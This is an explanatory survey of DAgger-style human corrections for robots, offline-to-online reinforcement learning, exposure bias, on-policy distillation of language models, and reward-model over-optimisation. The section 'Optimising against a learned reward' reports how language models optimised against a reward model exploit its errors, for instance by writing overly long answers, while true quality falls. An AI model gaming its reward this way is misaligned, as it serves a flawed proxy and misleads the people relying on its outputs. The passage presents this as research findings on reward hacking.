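Collecting labels while a half-trained policy controls a real robot can be dangerous. *HG-DAgger* lets a supervisor take over when the robot gets into trouble and adds the corrections to the data. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) notes that this requires someone to watch each robot continuously, and that an abrupt takeover can produce data unlike anything the policy would encounter alone. The paper's method requests intervention only when the measured contact force differs from the predicted one, so one person can supervise several robots. ThriftyDAgger uses the novelty and risk of a state to decide when to request intervention.

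A few rounds of corrections can make a large difference. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot learned to fold a box and hang up a jacket, starting from human demonstrations recorded without the robot. The table shows average progress through the two tasks:

| Data added | Before corrections | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected runs | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Only the segments a person controlled | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |

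Each round of corrections let the robot get further into the task, so the next round dealt with later failures. DAgger should work this way, since a policy cannot collect data about the last stage of a task until it can reach that stage.

*Recova* (2026) reports that corrections raised average success on real-robot tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. In *FlowDAgger* (2026), 5 to 20 corrected episodes per task raised average success across eight tasks from 48% to 77%. Fine-tuning the whole network reached 65%, so how a method uses a few corrections also matters. *RoboPrompt* (2026) found that success rose over the rounds even when people gave only occasional steering hints, and the number of hints needed fell or stayed about the same.

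Comparing performance before and after corrections does not show whether the gain came from the corrections or from having more data. Better evidence that the corrections themselves help comes from tests that hold the amount of data fixed, such as Li and Zhang's, and from the kart game, where extra demonstrations brought no improvement.

Human corrections are not always good, either. Humanoid robots are hard to control remotely, so *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers as data of mixed quality and learns from them by reinforcement learning instead of plain copying. Even a clumsy correction is informative, because the takeover marks what the robot did just before as a mistake. RLIF, a method described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), turns the start of each takeover into a negative reward. The prizewinning clothes-folding robot in *Learning to Fold* (2026) had no reward signal on the real machine, so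 its developer used takeovers as a crude substitute and gave the human's corrections the highest weight in training.

### How trying an action corrects its value

With rewards, an agent can correct some of its errors without an expert. Suppose it has three actions, always picks the one with the highest estimate, and moves that estimate halfway towards the outcome after each try:

| Action | True value | Estimate at first | After one try | After two tries |
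|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent picks A twice, gets less reward than it estimated both times, and switches to B. An offline learner with the same estimates would choose A forever. But without exploration, the interactive agent never tries C, the best action, because its low estimate of C is never corrected. If it takes a random action 10% of the time, it tries C about once in 30 decisions. The first try raises C's estimate to 5.5, and from then on the agent chooses C even when it isn't exploring.

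Because the chosen action has the highest estimate, the agent's loss has a simple bound:

value of the best action − value of the chosen action
≤ underestimate of the best action + overestimate of the chosen action.

Acting in the environment reduces the second term, but the first shrinks only if the agent explores or already has good records of the best action. When the agent settles on B, the first term is 5 and the second is zero, so their sum is 5, which is consistent with the actual loss of 3.

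In a task with many steps, even overestimates can persist. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls the loop in the example *corrective feedback* and shows that Q-learning may lack it even when the agent gathers its own data. The agent above learned A's true value by trying it. In a longer task, trying an action gives the agent only one reward, and Q-learning bootstraps, using the agent's own estimate for the value of the next state. If that estimate is wrong, repeating the action does not correct the action's value.

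Suppose a run has ten two-way choices and only the final state gives a reward. The agent passes through the first state in every run, but if it chooses at random, it reaches any particular final state only once in 1,024 runs on average. Errors therefore start in states with little data and spread to states with plenty. When a network shares parameters between states, correcting the value of one state can also make another state's correct value wrong. Kumar and colleagues construct tasks in which the number of training rounds needed grows exponentially with the horizon H, even though the learner has every possible transition and doesn't need to explore. Their remedy gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. On a set of simulated robot tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than that of SAC, the standard online method.

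### The tandem experiment

Acting in the environment usually helps a great deal. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) measured how much by pairing two Double DQN agents. The active agent played an Atari game and learned from its experience. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order, but played only in tests. Their networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting parameters. This setup extends the concurrent test that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup ran on the hopping robot.

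Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active agent. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar values to other actions. After 100 million steps, they disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation worsened during training.

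To find the cause, Ostrovski and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Result for the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the active agent's targets | Overestimation relative to the active agent disappears, but most of the performance gap remains |
| It trains more on each batch | Performance gets worse |
| The active agent takes more random actions | The gap narrows |
| It starts as an exact copy of a good agent, whose policy then stays fixed and supplies the data | Performance collapses in all but the easiest games |
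| 10% to 20% of its data come from its own play | The gap narrows substantially |
| Half of its data come from its own play | The gap disappears |

The first row suggests that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not create it. The copied agent also collapsed when it learned without bootstrapping, by plain regression on the returns that followed each recorded action. The remaining explanation is that networks extrapolate badly to actions that are rare in the data, and each network does so in its own way. The active agent's play corrects the active agent's errors, but the passive agent overrates different actions and has to try them itself to correct its estimates. The tests with the agent's own data covered only four games, so the exact shares may not carry over to other tasks.

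### Combining a log with practice

If half of the data can come from somebody else, an existing log should greatly reduce the practice an agent needs. The bound on the agent's loss shows that a log covering good behaviour keeps the agent from underestimating that behaviour, which would otherwise take exploration, while practice reveals what the agent overestimates. *Hybrid RL* (2022) presents an algorithm that uses both sources and shows theoretically that combining them avoids computational obstacles that affect each alone. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the combination can also need less data than either source alone. An earlier result found no such gain in the worst case, but it assumed that the learner started with only a behaviour policy it could run, not a log.

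*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD, a simple method that starts with untrained networks and fills half of every training batch from the log and half from the agent's own experience. The Q-values could still diverge with this setup alone, but layer normalisation prevented that without forbidding unfamiliar actions, which may be worth trying. RLPD also uses many Q-networks and several updates per step. It outperformed earlier methods by a factor of up to 2.5, with no pessimism and no offline training phase.

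The drawback is that an untrained agent has to act poorly before it improves, and with a small log it may not improve in time. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, RLPD learned to lift a cube but still had a success rate of zero at moving a can after 500,000 steps, although a policy cloned from the same data succeeded 60% of the time.

### Why performance drops at the switch

The alternative is to train the policy offline first and then let it practise in the environment. Its performance often drops at first. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) traced one cause to pessimism. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) often pushes its value estimates far below any return the agent could actually get. This does little harm offline as long as it ranks the actions correctly. But suppose the offline policy's action is worth 6 and CQL estimates it at 1. If the agent tries another action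 during practice and learns that it is worth 3, the policy switches to that worse action because 3 is higher than 1.

Cal-QL changes one line of CQL so that the penalty stops pushing a value down once that value falls to the average return of the behaviour recorded in the log. If that return is 4, the estimate for the good action stays at about 4 or higher, and an action worth 3 can't displace it. An action worth 5 still could, so the protection is partial. Cal-QL did best on nine of eleven tasks.

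In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a second cause, which appears when engineers discard the log at the switch to online training. The agent soon reaches state-action pairs that the log did not cover, and a pessimistic Q-function gives these pairs very low values. Those values enter the targets for the pairs just before them, and values spiral downwards. In a simulated kitchen, the performance of policies trained with CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) fell to almost zero and never recovered.

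WSRL first runs the offline policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and trains on that experience. It then switches to ordinary online learning with no pessimism. In a peg-insertion task on a real robot arm, this raised success from 13 to 20 out of 20 trials in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes for the first 5,000 steps. SERL, a robot-learning system built on RLPD, had the same log but no offline training phase, and still failed every trial after 50 minutes.

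Keeping the logged data in training prevents some of the early damage but may slow later progress, as Zhou and colleagues found for methods that continue to train pessimistically on that data. *ANCHOR* (2026) separates the two effects in four tasks, showing that removing the data can cause an early drop, while keeping CQL's penalty can lower the final success rate.

A third explanation is that poorly performing networks lie between the parameters learned offline and those reached by online training. *SMAC* tests networks along a straight line between the two. Where performance had dropped at the switch to online training, these intermediate networks also performed badly. Performance dropped for Cal-QL in three of four tasks, IQL in four of six and TD3+BC in five of six, although every agent began with 5,000 steps of its own data and kept using the log. The drop remained even when the log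 was large enough to learn an optimal policy offline.

The paper's method, also called SMAC, trains the Q-function so that its values rise towards the actions in successful recorded runs. Online SAC tends to produce Q-functions of this shape, so less has to change at the switch to online training. In all six tasks, SMAC improved without an initial drop in performance. In four of them, it lost 34% to 58% less total reward during practice than the best alternative. But estimating the shape takes three to four extra hours on a graphics processor. The valleys are weaker evidence than these results, because training need not follow a straight line. They may be another view of the same problem, in which badly scaled values lead training through worse policies.

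### Starting from a cloned policy

Many robots already have a good cloned policy but no Q-function. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same cloned policy in six simulated tasks. One also received a Q-function trained on the demonstrations, while the other started with a random one. The trained Q-function gave little or no lasting advantage and sometimes slowed learning. It estimates how good actions are if the agent keeps following the cloned policy afterwards, but the agent needs values for the better policy it will learn. Training the Q-function offline to favour better actions did not close this gap.

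Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained Q-function helped in mazes, where the logs covered many different routes, but helped little in some other tasks. Its usefulness therefore seems to depend on the data's coverage, and demonstrations contain few alternatives to compare. Dong and colleagues supplied alternatives by training several policies on the same demonstrations and running all of them before online learning started. This improved results by 26% on average over ordinary pretraining.

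The method in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Q2RL, derives the values from the cloned policy itself:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α × [log π(a | s) + entropy of π in s].

The value of action a in state s can be estimated as Q(s, a) = V(s) + α ln π(a|s) + αH(s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the cloned policy chooses a. V(s) is the average return when the cloned policy runs from s, which the robot measures in a few dozen trial runs. H(s) is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly. Including it makes the Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, average to V(s). Suppose V(s) is 5, α is 1, and the policy takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%. The entropy is 0.50, so the first action is worth 5 − 0.22 + 0.50 = 5.28 and the second 5 − 1.61 + 0.50 = 3.89. Rare actions get low values, which guards against overestimation. But the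 formula assumes that demonstrators choose better actions more often, so it also gives high values to bad actions that they chose often.

During practice, Q2RL compares the actions proposed by the cloned policy and a new policy in every state and takes the one with the higher estimated value. The cloned policy's Q-function stays fixed while the new policy's Q-function learns. On a real robot arm, after at most two and a half hours of practice, the success rate rose to 100% for inserting a peg, increased 3.75-fold for assembling pipes, and doubled for packing parts in a rearranged workspace. Comparing the two policies mattered more than the initial Q-values. With the comparison in place, starting from a random Q-function worked about as well, consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding.

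*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) also favours keeping the cloned policy fixed. Several methods continue cloning during practice to stay close to good behaviour. But once the log is no longer available, they can clone only the agent's own recent experience. The actions become less varied, the Q-function is trained on fewer alternatives, and the agent loses its original skill. Freezing the cloned policy improved three methods across seven groups of tasks.

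### Time and risk on a real robot

A temporary drop in performance matters little in simulation but can be expensive on a real machine. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 24 simulated runs took a median of 12,000 steps, and at most 38,000, to return to their offline performance. At ten decisions a second, that would be 20 minutes and just over an hour of worse behaviour. Recovery took far longer in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), where the performance of a hopping robot trained with IQL dropped sharply and needed much of a million-step run to recover and improve. The 2026 paper recommends keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates.

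Exploration can also be unsafe. When Q2RL's developers trained a rival method on the peg task, the arm twice pressed against the board so hard that it shut down, even though they had tuned the controller carefully. This never happened with Q2RL, which they attribute partly to a cloning term that keeps actions smooth, but that term sometimes prevented perfect success in simulation.

Learning from rewards still involves people. In the Q2RL experiments, an operator decided when the robot had succeeded, gave it the reward and reset the scene after each attempt. Supervision can take less human effort as the policy improves. In one later session of *Recova*, four robot stations ran at once for 14 minutes, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people controlled the robots for 11% of the total station time.

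## The same errors in language model training

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The model is the policy, and the horizon H is the number of tokens it generates. *Supervised fine-tuning* uses good answers supplied by people or a stronger model, and trains the model to predict each token of an answer from the tokens before it. This is behaviour cloning with the log loss.

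During training, the text before each token always comes from the expert. When people use the model, it continues from its own tokens, which may include mistakes. Language researchers call this form of covariate shift *exposure bias*.

### Does exposure bias harm the text?

Arora and colleagues measured exposure bias in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The expert was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model received the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages from such articles and continued each one up to a length of 512 tokens. Its total error grew faster than the length. When the model sampled tokens from its own probabilities, the error was 39% higher than if it had kept the error rate it had on human text, and it was 61% higher when the model always took the most probable token. Mistakes therefore compounded, but far less than the H²ε bound allows,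 which at this length is 512 times the error without compounding.

Perplexity, the standard measure of prediction error on held-out text, did not detect the problem. It correlated almost perfectly with the error on human text, but its correlation with the error on the model's own text was only 0.40. The stand-in expert is also a small model and may judge strange text badly, which weakens the measurement.

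In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues found little harm from having a model continue its own text. They gave a model either human text or its own text and compared the 20 tokens it wrote next. Automatic quality scores differed by about 1%, and the difference did not grow as the given text became longer. Human raters scored quality at 3.61 out of 5 after 60 tokens of human text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own. Even when the words of the given text were in random order, the model's writing improved as it went on.

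Both results can be right. The texts that He and colleagues studied were about 100 tokens long, and at that length the excess that Arora and colleagues measured would still have been small. Errors are also easy to recover from in open-ended writing (recoverability u is small, in the terms used for driving), because an odd sentence about an air marshal does not prevent a sensible one from following.

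Errors do more damage in arithmetic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after log 0.5 / log p steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. But the tested models became less accurate as the task went on. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell below one half within 15 turns even for the best model in the main test, which had 32 billion parameters.

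To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. With the length unchanged, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose. This happened even in models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct. This is good evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue the text in the most likely way, and in human writing a page of wrong sums probably does continue with another wrong sum. The slot-machine learner made the same error when it treated its own pulls as the expert's.

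Models trained to reason before they answer were immune in this test. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a counter the model only had to raise by one at each step held up where the running total failed.

However, reasoning does not always protect a model from mistakes in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong draft solution in the prompts of 11 reasoning models and asked them to check it before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On ten hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 lost less than one point and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. The drafts often came from other models, so the experiment measures how much a mistake in the prompt lowers accuracy, not how often a model would make that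 mistake itself.

### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the ordinary form, the student learns from texts that the teacher wrote, which is behaviour cloning. *On-policy distillation* uses texts that the student wrote. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
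2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token of that answer, given the tokens before it.
3. Each token receives the score log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9. The negative of the average score is the *reverse KL divergence* between student and teacher. It is zero only if the two give every token the same probability.

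In one example, the question is how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. A student model with 4 billion parameters treated the problem as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. A teacher model with 235 billion parameters gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the preceding text.

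In DAgger, too, the learner chooses the states and the expert supplies the correct action for each. Here the expert is a program, so labels are easy to obtain, and it can supply a probability for every possible token as well as a single correct one. Most language model versions also train only on the student's latest answers, whereas DAgger keeps all its data.

Scoring each token separately ignores its effect on later tokens. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this approach myopic and contrasts it with scoring whole sequences, which amounts to reinforcement learning. If the student can match the teacher everywhere, both approaches have the same optimum. A student too small to match the teacher may do better by avoiding texts it cannot continue well, but scoring tokens separately does not reward this. Thinking Machines tried taking later tokens into account and saw no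 improvement.

### From T5 to Qwen3

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues made the link to imitation learning explicit in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). Their teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and their students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. Averaged over the students, the gains from on-policy distillation were 2.1 times those from the usual methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. For the smallest student, on-policy distillation with 5% of the articles and no reference summaries beat ordinary distillation on the whole dataset.

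Larger models followed. Thinking Machines reproduces these figures from the technical report on Qwen3, for a student with 8 billion parameters and a competition mathematics test:

| Training | Score on AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the teacher's texts | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

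In its own replication, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that ordinary distillation would have needed 2 million. On-policy distillation took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Ordinary distillation would have taken an estimated 1.5 × 10²¹ if the teacher's texts already existed, or 4.9 × 10²¹ if the teacher first had to write them, which is roughly 9 to 30 times as much compute. These estimates are extrapolated from a smaller run, since nobody ran ordinary distillation at the full scale.

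The comparison with reinforcement learning provides little evidence about covariate shift, because both methods train on the student's own texts. The saving more likely comes from the teacher scoring every token, while reinforcement learning on such problems gives one number per answer. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that every lab it covers justifies the method this way. Agarwal and colleagues provide better evidence by varying the share of student-written texts. On school mathematics problems, training only on the student's solutions beat training on fixed solutions or a mixture of the two.

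By 2026 the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 had also adopted the method. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applied it at an earlier stage of training, where the student continues passages from ordinary text and the teacher scores up to 512 tokens of each continuation.

### When the teacher's scores mislead

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That protects the student only to the extent that the teacher's probabilities are a good guide. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) distilled a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had already improved. The teacher had slightly better test scores, but the student got worse, falling to about its level before reinforcement learning. Using a much weaker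 teacher, an earlier version of the student itself, had almost the same effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the student copies the teacher's way of reasoning whether or not it suits the student. Distillation helped when the teacher reasoned in a similar way to the student and had learned something the student had not. First training the student on the teacher's texts also rescued some failing runs.

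They also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable further into an answer. One possible explanation is that the student's mistakes have by then produced text unlike the teacher's training data, so the teacher faces covariate shift too. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this in agents, which act over many turns in a live environment. It picked late states where student and teacher disagreed most and let the teacher take over. In every environment, the teacher did better from those states than the student had. The teacher could evidently still act well there, so unfamiliar states are at most part of the reason its scores fail to teach the student.

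Having the teacher score more tokens also has diminishing returns. When *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) held the students' texts fixed and increased the number of scored tokens, each increase helped less than the one before, partly because what a student learns at one position carries over to others.

### Optimising against a learned reward

A similar overestimation occurs when a language model learns from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This favours answers whose scores are too high, just as taking a maximum over Q-values favours actions whose values are overestimated.

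Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its choices in up to 90,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one as well. The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

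The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the original one. The true score, measured from the original policy, then closely follows

d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from, n | d | True score |
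|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In the formula for reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

Random noise alone cannot explain the fall in the true score. If the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 above average has a true score 1 above average, on average. Selecting answers with higher scores then still raises the true score, but by less than the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and optimisation then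 produces answers that are far too long. The network in the throttle example made the same error when it extended a trend beyond its data.

More comparisons and larger reward models both reduced over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more. A penalty on the KL divergence, a common safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the true score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

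### Coverage and pessimism without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It treats an answer's reward as the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The loss includes only the compared answers, but training can also change the probability of all others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods over-optimise too. GPT-4 judged the answers, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation.

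This is because a cautious method needs less coverage from its data than one that simply maximises its estimates. Suppose the comparisons include many excellent short answers but no rambling ones. That is enough for the cautious method, but the other may overrate rambling answers because it has no data on them. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) formalises this distinction and argues that the usual KL penalty is too weak. It proposes adding a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the probability ratio, whereas KL grows with the ratio's logarithm. For an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely, the logarithm is only 6.9.

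Other remedies resemble those for Q-functions. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) adds a supervised fine-tuning loss, much as TD3+BC adds a cloning term, and proves that this loss guards against errors on answers the data covers poorly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models and uses the lowest of their implied rewards, as SAC-N does with Q-values. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a model should move from its starting point for a given number of comparisons, since the right degree of caution should depend on the amount of data.

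### Fresh comparisons

Fixed comparisons use answers from an earlier model, so they become less representative of the current model's answers as training continues. Fresh comparisons of the current model's answers reveal which ones the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curve that if a language model covers the distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final true score is β × d × log k higher than if it covers the same distance in one round. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same.

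*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites eight studies in which fresh data clearly beat fixed human comparisons. Its theory attributes the advantage to coverage. A better model writes better answers, so the next batch of comparisons covers good answers more fully, provided the batches are large enough. Fresh answers often come with a different judge, which can distort a comparison between the two kinds of data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) avoids this problem by relabelling the fixed data with the same preference model that judges the fresh answers.

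Fresh data cannot correct every error. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that the comparisons contain only answers the model generates, so good answers it rarely writes stay undiscovered. An agent has the same problem if it never tries its best action because it underestimates that action's value.

### Where the analogy breaks

Adding a token to a text always has the same result, whereas a driver cannot be sure where a turn of the wheel will lead. A language model can also restart from any point in a text and continue differently, which a car on a real road cannot do. Covariate shift remains, because being able to predict the resulting text does not reveal what an expert would write next. When agents search the web or run programs, part of the next state comes from outside, so the result of an action is again uncertain.

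The difference matters more for overestimation. A reward model that scores whole answers learns from people's choices, so its training targets contain none of its own estimates. In the Q-learning example with ten equally good actions, bootstrapping raised a bias of 1.54 to about 152. A reward model's bias enters only once, when training or selection favours the highest scores. Some reinforcement learning methods, including the one Gao and colleagues used, also train a value network to make updates less noisy, and that network may bootstrap. But the value network's errors do not change a finished answer's score.
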